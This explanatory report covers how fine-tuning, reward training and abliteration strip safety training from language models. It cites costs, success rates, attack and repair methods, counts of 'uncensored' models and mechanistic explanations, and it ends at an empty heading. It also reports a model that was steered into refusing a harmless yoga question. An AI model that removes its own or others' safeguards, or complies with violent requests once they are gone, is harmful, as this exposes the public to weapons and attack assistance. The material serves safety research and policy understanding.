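# Fine-tuning AI models for violence: how safety training is undone and how it might be protected

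## What does it mean to turn an AI model into a weapon by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on new examples or rewards. Companies and researchers use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers or summarising medical notes. It can also fit a model to violent tasks, meaning work that contributes to injuring or killing people, such as designing a weapon, selecting targets or planning an attack. Most publicly available language models decline such requests because their developers trained them to. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model carry out requests it would otherwise decline.

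Whether a fine-tuned model counts as a weapon depends on who trained it, for what purpose, and what it could do before fine-tuning. It helps to know first what training changes inside a model.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights. It gives the network an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next error will be smaller. For practical purposes the finished weights are the model, and anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run it.

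Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts all of them. Predicting the text of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the weights come to hold a great deal of knowledge, both dangerous and harmless. The resulting base model is not yet an assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls it a "document generator". It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

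Post-training turns the base model into one that answers requests. Developers first train it on written demonstrations of good replies, then with rewards. Safety training is part of this stage and uses both methods. It aims to make the model decline harmful requests while leaving it otherwise as capable as before. Rewards are useful because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, safety is hard to write down as one correct answer, and it is easier to show people several answers and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as rewards for the language model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the algorithm also limits how much each update can change the model, to preserve the language abilities it gained in pretraining.

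Safety examples are a small part of this material, at least where its contents are public. In the research pipeline behind *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), about 7% of the training conversations concerned safety (150,000 of 2.15 million), as did about 10% of the pairs of better and worse answers (26,000 of 270,000). Commercial developers rarely disclose these proportions.

A model's refusals come from the same weights as everything else it does, not from a separate component. Training adjusts those weights until declining is the most probable continuation of a harmful request. A later user who fine-tunes the model adjusts them again by the same mathematics, but on data they choose. This fine-tuning has three common forms.

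- **Fine-tuning on examples.** The trainer supplies requests paired with the desired answers, and the algorithm changes the weights so that each of those answers becomes more probable. A hospital could do this with a large collection of radiological images and reports.
- **Fine-tuning by reward.** The model produces its own answers, and a score from a person, another model or an automatic check determines which become more probable. The trainer needs no model answers, only a way to recognise good ones, which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming.
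- **Adapters.** The trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that software adds to them. A model with billions of weights may need only a few million extra ones, so the work takes less memory and money. Either examples or rewards can supply the training signal.

### Three senses of "weapon"

A fine-tuned model can advise a person on how to make a weapon or plan an attack, and the person does the rest. Research on harmful fine-tuning mostly tests for this because researchers only have to send a request and read the reply. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

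A model can also do part of the work of a weapons system, such as picking out likely targets in drone imagery or writing guidance code. Another machine or a hurried officer may act on the output without much checking, so accuracy and speed matter as much as compliance. A model that answers every request but misidentifies one vehicle in ten could be worse than useless. The model is also less certain to refuse these tasks than violent requests in conversation. Software that steers a munition has much in common with software that steers a delivery drone, so a model trained to refuse openly violent requests may still help write it.

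The remaining sense is looser and covers models that become harmful in general, giving malicious advice or acting against their users on matters unrelated to their new training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it results from fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. It can happen even if nobody asked for violence. Such a model is dangerous, but its owner cannot direct the harm, and a military buyer would consider the behaviour a defect.

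These outcomes need different evidence. A transcript in which a model explains how to hurt someone is evidence that it can act as an adviser, but very little evidence that it could find a target.

### Who does the training

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Users can adapt it to their own work and keep private data on their own machines, and researchers can study it. But open weights also give a stranger with violent aims nearly complete freedom, because the developer cannot recall the weights or watch what people do with them. A developer that runs its own model can add filters that block harmful requests and answers, but a stranger who runs the model can switch them off. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that worst-case tests of open models include malicious fine-tuning.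 It also reports that advanced open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. China in particular has embraced open models, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credit this with narrowing its gap with the United States.

The customer of a fine-tuning service has much less freedom, because the company trains its closed model on the customer's data and keeps the weights. The company can inspect the data, test the new model before giving the customer access, monitor its use and close the account, but it may still fail to stop harmful training. Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites their experiment as proof that the problem extends beyond open weights. The paper also describes removal as far cheaper,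 and irreversible, once the weights are public.

A developer, or a military with its own copy of a model, has the weights and often the original training data, and is not subject to anyone else's filters. It can leave out the safety examples, or write new ones that train the model to do what the old ones trained it to refuse. An armed force that wants help planning strikes has an obvious reason to do so. Technical protections designed to stop outsiders give little help against an owner who has decided to remove them, and the remaining restraints are laws, contracts and the organisation's own rules.

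Some people remove safeguards without intending to. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tests the case of a developer who fine-tunes an open model on harmless data, loses some of its refusals in the process, and publishes the result. This unintended loss is called safety erosion. The developer has no violent purpose, but a stranger who does can download the weakened model and use it.

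### Willingness and ability

A model is useful for violence only if it complies with the request and answers correctly. These two conditions are usually called willingness and ability. "Willingness" here refers only to how often the model complies, not to any inner attitude.

Safety training acts mainly on a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested this by measuring willingness and ability separately in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, before and after removing their safeguards. To measure willingness, they sent the models openly dangerous questions and counted how many the models answered. To measure ability, they used a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 individually harmless questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. These questions stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers.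 The researchers counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so even a model that would have refused in a written reply received a score.

On the biology questions, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, though one 70-billion-weight version complied far more often. With safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%. The original models already had the knowledge, since removing the safeguards hardly changed their knowledge scores, which rose with size from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

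The researchers then multiplied the two figures to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. A model that scores 80% on knowledge and complies with 5% of requests gets an estimate of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If compliance rises to 95%, the estimate becomes 0.76, although the model has learned nothing new about weapons. The multiplication also explains why the difference grew with size in both families, since the better-informed model gives more correct answers when compliance is high.

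The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is rough. A model might be worse at answering dangerous questions than at choosing among harmless options, in which case the estimate would overstate the danger. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, though by less in the larger models. The models date from 2024 and had fairly simple safety training. The exact numbers matter less than the pattern, which is that for general knowledge, pretraining had supplied the ability and safety training had mostly suppressed its use.

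That pattern fits a model used as an adviser better than one used as part of a weapons system. A general model may answer chemistry questions well and still be poor at telling a troop carrier from a lorry in blurred infrared video. Removing its refusals does not fix this, because the model needs training on suitable images and careful testing. Fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove restraint, but the two need different data, and examples of a model complying are much easier to get than good military data.

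### Attack success rate

The usual measure of willingness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers after an attack. If a model answers 40 of 200 such requests after harmful fine-tuning, the rate is 20%. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, compares this rate with the share of unsafe responses without any attack. If the model in the example had already answered 10 of the 200 requests, or 5%, before fine-tuning, then the fine-tuning would account for 15 of the 20 percentage points.

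Most of the careful work on this measure concerns jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that an unmodified model answers them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that many were not harmful, including one for tips on adult dating apps. The models in the original study had "failed" on 31% to 52% of the set without any attack. A high rate on such questions is weak evidence of danger. The questions also have to cover the kind of harm being studied. Dombrowski and colleagues found that existing sets leaned towards common crime, so they wrote 1,111 questions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. Even those would not show whether a model would help to select targets for an air strike.

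A person or program must also judge whether each reply counts as an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one attack on three models in two ways. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that graded replies for refusal, detail and persuasiveness counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only rephrased the request.

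A better judge can still give misleading results if it makes different mistakes on different models. Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate of harmful answers is then *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two equally unsafe systems, each with *a* = 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If *t* and *f* are 76% and 16% for one system, and 90% and 30% for the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Their analysis does not cover fine-tuning attacks, but the same arithmetic applies. If fine-tuning makes a model's prose worse or stranger, the judge may err more often, and part of the apparent change in safety will come from the judge's errors.

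The number of tries matters as well, since many studies count a request as answered if any one of several replies succeeds. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has roughly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023 with its safety training intact, 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once according to the keyword check, and half did according to the stricter judge. A researcher who allows the fine-tuned model a hundred tries and the original only one could therefore report a large effect even if the fine-tuning had changed nothing.

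## Can further training undo safety training, and at what cost?

Fine-tuning can undo most of a model's safety training, and it usually costs very little. Three research groups reported this in October 2023. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later researchers have repeated the result on newer ones, sometimes with far less data or money.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models, a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had published openly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune. They trained each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied, then tested the models on 330 different harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the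 main measure was the share of replies that received a 5.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such a reply to 1.8% of the requests. After training on ten examples, for which OpenAI charged less than 20 cents, it did so for 88.8%. Llama 2 needed slightly more training, rising from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and 80.3% with fifty. Using a hundred examples instead of fifty made little difference to either model. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model about eleven kinds of harm, so the models mostly learned a general habit of complying. The harmful examples passed OpenAI's screening of training data at the time, and the researchers told the company before they published.

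Fine-tuning has undone safety training in models from several developers. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested eight open models from five organisations in different countries, some of which had used 100,000 or 200,000 examples in their safety training. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful questions with answers, which took about an hour on one GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. The original models had answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions, while the fine-tuned models answered between 98.0% and 99.5%.

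The test questions came from three categories that the researchers had kept out of the training data: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. Compliance therefore spread to new subjects, and it also spread to new languages. After training in English only, a Llama 2 model answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from less than 20% in either language before. The test is weaker evidence about violence because it left out the researchers' separate category for physical harm.

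Yang and colleagues found that the attack did little damage to the models' general abilities, which makes it more serious. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 averaged 55.8 on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and language before fine-tuning and 55.1 afterwards. A few of the other models improved slightly.

All of these open models were small. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They trained a small adapter on a single GPU and left the original weights unchanged. The work cost under $200, including generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5. Fine-tuning changed the model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 62% to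 63%.

Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak. On another test, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of requests when jailbroken, while the smallest and largest fine-tuned models refused none with the same jailbreak. These figures count only refusals, and nobody graded the replies for accuracy, so a reply that does not refuse may still be useless. The researchers searched for stock phrases of refusal, and for the set of 783 a person also read every reply to catch refusals the search had missed. They withheld the modified weights, the training data and the exact method.

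The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's next model, in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-weight version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Those sums cover only renting a GPU, whereas Lermen and colleagues' $200 also paid for data, so the drop is smaller than it looks. But most people who want such a model don't need to pay even that, because the finished adapter is a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of Llama 3.

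### Safety erosion from harmless data

Qi and colleagues' second finding was that the training data need not be harmful at all. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of conversations about images. These are the kinds of data a company might use to make a model more helpful, and for Llama 2 the researchers followed the officially recommended procedure. The share of test requests that drew a reply with the highest harm rating rose in every case:

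| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting figures for the same model differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

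The increases, of about 12 to 26 percentage points, are much smaller than the 80 to 90 points that 100 harmful examples produced, and most of the safeguards remained. But a developer who relied on a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo from before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca would have underestimated the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers almost sixfold. The safeguards also weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds, in both models and with all the data sets.

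Mixing safety examples into the harmless data reduced the harm but did not prevent it. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, which was still more than three times its rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 did not lower the rate any further.

Later work has confirmed the effect on newer models, and the literature review in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists four further studies that found it. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even training on school mathematics problems made Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models substantially less safe, though the loss was less extreme than with harmful data. The researchers also proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the model's internal representation of refusal. They reported that it kept far more of the safeguards while the model still did well at mathematics. This is encouraging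 for careful developers, although the comparison comes from the method's designers.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also weakens safety training in language models that take sound as input. After fine-tuning, those models could still detect harmful requests but were less likely to refuse them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning of text models disrupts the mechanism that leads to a refusal, and that the safeguards are fragile and recoverable for the same reason. The studies agree that a fine-tuned copy of a safe model may not be safe, but they use different tests, so their percentages cannot be compared to show whether safety training erodes more or less in newer models than in older ones.

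### Training on a single request

The attackers in the 2023 experiments needed a set of harmful answers for the model to imitate. In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *GRP-Obliteration* that reward training can undo safety training without such a set. They gave a model a harmful request and let it write several answers. A second model scored each answer by how directly it carried out the request and how detailed and usable it was. Training then made the first model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeated. Developers commonly use the same algorithm to make models better behaved, so the researchers only had to change what it rewarded.

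Microsoft researchers weakened the safeguards of all 15 language models they tried by training each on a single request. The models had between 7 and 20 billion weights and included members of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The request was fairly mild; it concerned disinformation and did not mention violence or crime. Yet by Microsoft's account, the 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS model became more compliant in every category of a standard safety test. On average, the method removed safeguards more thoroughly than earlier techniques, and the models kept most of their general ability on six other tests.

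Although the method uses a single request, the model writes many answers to it and the judge grades them all. Those grades provide much of the information that the harmful examples provided in 2023. The attacker has less data to collect, but still needs computing power to generate and grade the answers, and a judge that will grade harmful text. Neither is a serious obstacle for an attacker with open weights, but the result does not mean that one odd question in the training data can make a model lose its safeguards by accident.

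Microsoft says that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many deployments, and it advises developers to repeat their safety tests whenever they adapt a model. Repeating the tests can help companies that worry about weakening the safeguards by accident, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove them.

### Removing safeguards and putting them back

How well fine-tuning undoes safety training depends on the method and the model. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) compared six methods. Four train a model to imitate example answers. The other two use pairs of answers, one marked as better. For a harmful request, a developer would mark the refusal as better, and an attacker swaps the labels.

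The researchers tried each method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They then asked each model 1,900 harmful questions and had three other models vote on whether each reply was unsafe. A method that combines imitation with paired answers weakened safety training the most overall. One of the imitation methods had hardly any effect. Gemma 2 resisted all the imitation methods, and only the combined method had much effect on it.

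Gemma 2's resistance shows that developers' choices can make safety training harder to remove. But it is a weak defence on its own, because an attacker with the weights can try one method after another and needs only one to work. The other three models gave unsafe answers significantly more often after training on only thirteen harmful examples, one for each category of harm in the training data.

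Undoing safety training also reduces a model's general ability, by an amount that depends on the method. The four original models averaged 74.7 out of 100 on tests of general ability. The average fell to 68.5 with the method that needed the fewest harmful examples, apparently because the models became slightly worse at following instructions. With the combined method, it fell only to 73.6.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the damage in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 by fine-tuning them on public safety data. Direct preference optimization, which learns only from the paired answers and does not imitate either of them, usually restored more safety than the other methods. However, it cost Llama 3.1 a notable amount of general ability. When the researchers applied the methods to versions of Gemma 2 that had withstood the attack, a few made the model less safe.

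The researchers suggest that the best methods for attack and repair differ because refusals are much alike, while safe answers are more varied. An attacker wants to break one narrow behaviour, so training the model to copy the opposite behaviour works well. In repair, a model that copies a few hundred safe answers tends to pick up their wording, whereas one that compares them with worse answers may learn more of what makes them safe.

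Over five rounds of alternating attack and repair on Llama 3.1, each attack tended to achieve less than the one before, each repair left more unsafe answers than the last, and the model's general ability fell slightly. This kind of repair could help a company that wants to host a model from an unknown source, but it doesn't change other copies, including the unsafe one its maker still has.

These were small models, and Microsoft's were not much larger. The researchers left out closed models for legal reasons and full reinforcement learning from human feedback because of its cost. Neither paper is direct evidence about the largest open models of 2026. However, Lermen and colleagues succeeded with a model of 70 billion weights, which gives no reason to expect that size alone protects a model.

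### Abliteration and the number of modified models

Abliteration, the most popular way to remove safeguards in 2026, involves no fine-tuning and instead edits a model's weights directly to remove the internal signal that leads to refusal. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free abliteration tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The newspaper also ran tests with Alice, an AI security company, in which a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowded indoor space. The Irish Times carried the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

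The report gives examples of answers rather than a success rate, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments of how thoroughly the safeguards were removed. But it shows that people other than researchers can remove them. Journalists did so in minutes with a free program, while researchers in 2023 had needed a training run. Google did not dispute the finding and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment.

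NPR reported the same month that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models now outnumber those on the site that lost their guardrails in other ways.

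Some of the more striking claims come from people with a stake in them. The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, that those models had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards of Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The chief executive of Alice, which sells safety testing to AI developers and so gains when they take the threat seriously, told NPR that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now remove safeguards. The claims may still be true, and the newspaper's own ten-minute test is consistent with them, but neither report independently confirms the download figure. That figure also doesn't show how many people use the models, because one person or program can download the same file many times.

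Academic counts are larger, partly because they cover more than abliteration. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. If NPR's figure of about 600 abliterated models in 2024 is right, most of the early uncensored models probably came from fine-tuning or other methods. Some models on the list never had safety training, such as GPT-J, a base model from 2021.

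A second count, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), shows how much the total depends on what is counted. The researchers searched Hugging Face for likely keywords and known producers, then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. They found 12,360 repositories, the site's name for project pages, connected to the removal of safeguards. Only 3,471 of these, fewer than three in ten, held original modified models and so represent a new removal of safeguards. The rest were compressed copies, mergers of several models and harmful data sets, which mainly make the modified models easier to find and run. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that build in an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default, so a person can end up using a modified model without having removed any safeguards themselves.

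### From answers to harm

Every experiment so far has examined only the text a model produces. Yang and colleagues went a little further than most by having two people rate the replies of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. The raters judged 76% of the replies extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful, but did not test whether the advice would work. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the best open model of its day. They thought models of that time posed a limited risk of misuse, but expected later ones to be more dangerous.

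The counts of models and downloads also don't measure harm, because some people want an unrestricted model for lawful reasons. Security researchers use them in their work, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police may use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Others object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss, and the tool's developer gave this as the reason for making it.

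The evidence of violent use is anecdotal. NPR cites the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, which found someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claiming to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy a particular building. The claim is unverified. On a cybercrime forum, according to Alice, one user recommended the abliteration tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show that people with violent or criminal aims know about these models and are interested in them, but not that a model has made an attack possible.

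Better evidence will be hard to get, because developers cannot monitor how people use open models. If someone has used a modified one to help commit violence, the first to find out will probably be the investigators who examine that person's computer.

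## Why is safety training so easy to undo?

Some developers use 100,000 or more examples to train a model to refuse, but fine-tuning it on a hundred different examples can undo most of that training. Researchers have offered four main explanations: safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply, refusal depends largely on one signal inside the model, safety depends on a small share of the weights, and the model retains dangerous knowledge from pretraining. The explanations overlap, and none is complete. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most about 70 billion weights, because researchers need access to the weights to study a model's internals.

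### The opening words of a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible next token a probability. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues used these probabilities to find where in a reply safety training had changed a model. (Qi had also led the 2023 experiment with ten harmful examples.) The researchers fed 330 harmful answers, token by token, to a base model and its safety-trained version, and compared the two models' predictions at each position.

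Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the safety-trained model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the base model gives it *q*(*v*), then

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, and the safety-trained model gave them 99% and 1% where the base model gave them 30% and 70%. Then *D* would be about 1.14.

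In both Llama 2 and Gemma, *D* was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained models continued it much as their base models would have.

The researchers confirmed this by choosing how the replies began. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its replies had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained version normally refused, but when its reply had to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With the first forty tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

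The training data partly explain this. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, because it would be odd to write half an answer and then decline. Reward training scores the model's own replies, so once nearly all of these open with a refusal, few harmful replies are left to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well, so training has little left to correct. If the base model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction (how strongly the prediction responds to a change in the weights) is at most *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. This limit is 0.14*C* at a probability of 99% and rises to *C* at 50%, where it rules out very little. The researchers note that probabilities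 around 50% are already high for ordinary text, so the proof describes an idealised case. Their measurements do show the base models' confidence rising sharply after the first few tokens.

If refusal depends on the opening of an answer, fine-tuning only needs to change a short stretch of text. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens received the largest corrections. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the model's weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

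A toy example shows why the change can be so abrupt. Training acts more directly on a token's log-odds than on its probability. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't. A model that opens with a refusal 99% of the time has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If fine-tuning lowers them by 6, to −1.4, the refusal rate falls to about 20%. A model that refuses 99.99% of the time starts at 9.2, so the same change would leave it refusing 96% of the time. Before fine-tuning, a test with a hundred requests could easily miss the difference between these two models. These numbers are only illustrative, since real fine-tuning shifts different requests by different amounts.

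Shallow safety training may also help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards. Developers train models to begin helpful replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while specialised training data usually begin with the answer itself. The first corrections to the model are therefore large, and Qi and colleagues suspect that they also disrupt the phrases that open refusals. When they trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten adjustments and only 25.5% after more than 600.

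But Gemma's safety training was also shallow, and the same summarising data raised its rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The researchers trained Gemma with smaller adjustments, which may explain some of the gap. Still, knowing where in a reply the change lies is not enough to predict how much safety a model will lose or to tell what has changed inside the network.

### One direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These numbers act as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction may correspond to a concept such as humour or truth. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared models' activations when processing harmful and harmless requests. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion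 weights, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal.

Suppressing activity along this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, while increasing that activity made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by changing the weights so that the network can no longer produce activity along that direction. The model still processes the request and composes a reply, but without the signal that would have led it to refuse. Abliteration therefore needs neither training nor examples of harmful answers. The researchers put the computing cost for a 70-billion-weight model at less than $5.

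After the edit, the smallest Llama 2 model answered 79.9% of 159 harmful requests, but only 22.6% when each request came with Meta's standing safety instructions. Anyone who runs the model can leave those instructions out. Qwen models answered roughly three-quarters or more of the requests either way.

Later work has shown that refusal is more complicated than "a single direction". In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it (both summarised in *Minionese*, 2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals, including some unrelated to safety, such as refusals of unclear requests. The groups had distinct directions, yet strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off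 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. An attacker may therefore have more to remove than the 2024 result suggests, though the thousands of abliterated models online show that removing a single direction often works well enough.

Arditi and colleagues edited their models rather than fine-tuning them, so their experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning removes the same signal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* traces the damage from harmless fine-tuning to the later parts of the network, which turn the model's internal representation of safety into a refusal. The representation itself stays intact. The damage occurred even when the data contained no unusual examples that conflicted with safety, so screening out such examples would not be enough to prevent it.

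*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model can keep writing a harmful reply even when its activations contain the information it needs to refuse. The longer the reply became, the more clearly the activations marked it as harmful. The researchers could read this signal much better at the special markers that normally open a model's turn than at the words of the reply.

### A small share of the weights

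In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that matter for safety and little else. They scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models for their importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks, then disabled those that ranked high only for refusals. Disabling less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while the smaller model's average score on six general tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%.

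Disabling the weights most important for refusals, without sparing those that also served ordinary tasks, reduced the average to about 35%. Refusal therefore depends on many of the same weights as everything else the model does. This overlap is necessary because a model cannot refuse to help with fraud unless it can recognize that a request is about fraud.

Safety may rest on few weights, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing them during fine-tuning usually did little to protect it. They used harmless training data and froze up to 67% of the weights, starting with those most important for safety. After training on 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Freezing made a substantial difference only with ten examples, where it lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. These figures come from a keyword check and probably overstate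 the harm, but the comparison still shows that freezing helped little. The results suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

Safety training depends on a small share of a model's weights, which explains why deleting those weights can undo it. This explains less about fine-tuning, which can apparently undo safety training without changing them.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has a separate place in a model. In its experiments, the directions in the weights that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. These results can be reconciled with evidence that removing particular components disables safety, because a component can be necessary for safe behaviour without producing it alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise warns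 that findings about particular components apply only to the models tested and do not show that safety is a filter added at the end.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why harmless training can damage safety even if the sensitive part of the network is small. Early changes to the network may miss that part, but the mathematics of the new task pushes later changes towards the few directions in which a small movement does great damage. In this theory, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training does sixteen times the damage.

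Such a law implies a slow start, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that Llama 2 lost most of the affected safeguards within ten adjustments. This does not refute the theory, because the theory and the experiment measure different quantities. Researchers do not yet agree on the geometry, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* poses another difficulty for the theory. It found that safety training made the relevant geometry flatter and more stable, and that sharpness became concentrated in the later layers only during fine-tuning.

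### Knowledge that stays in place

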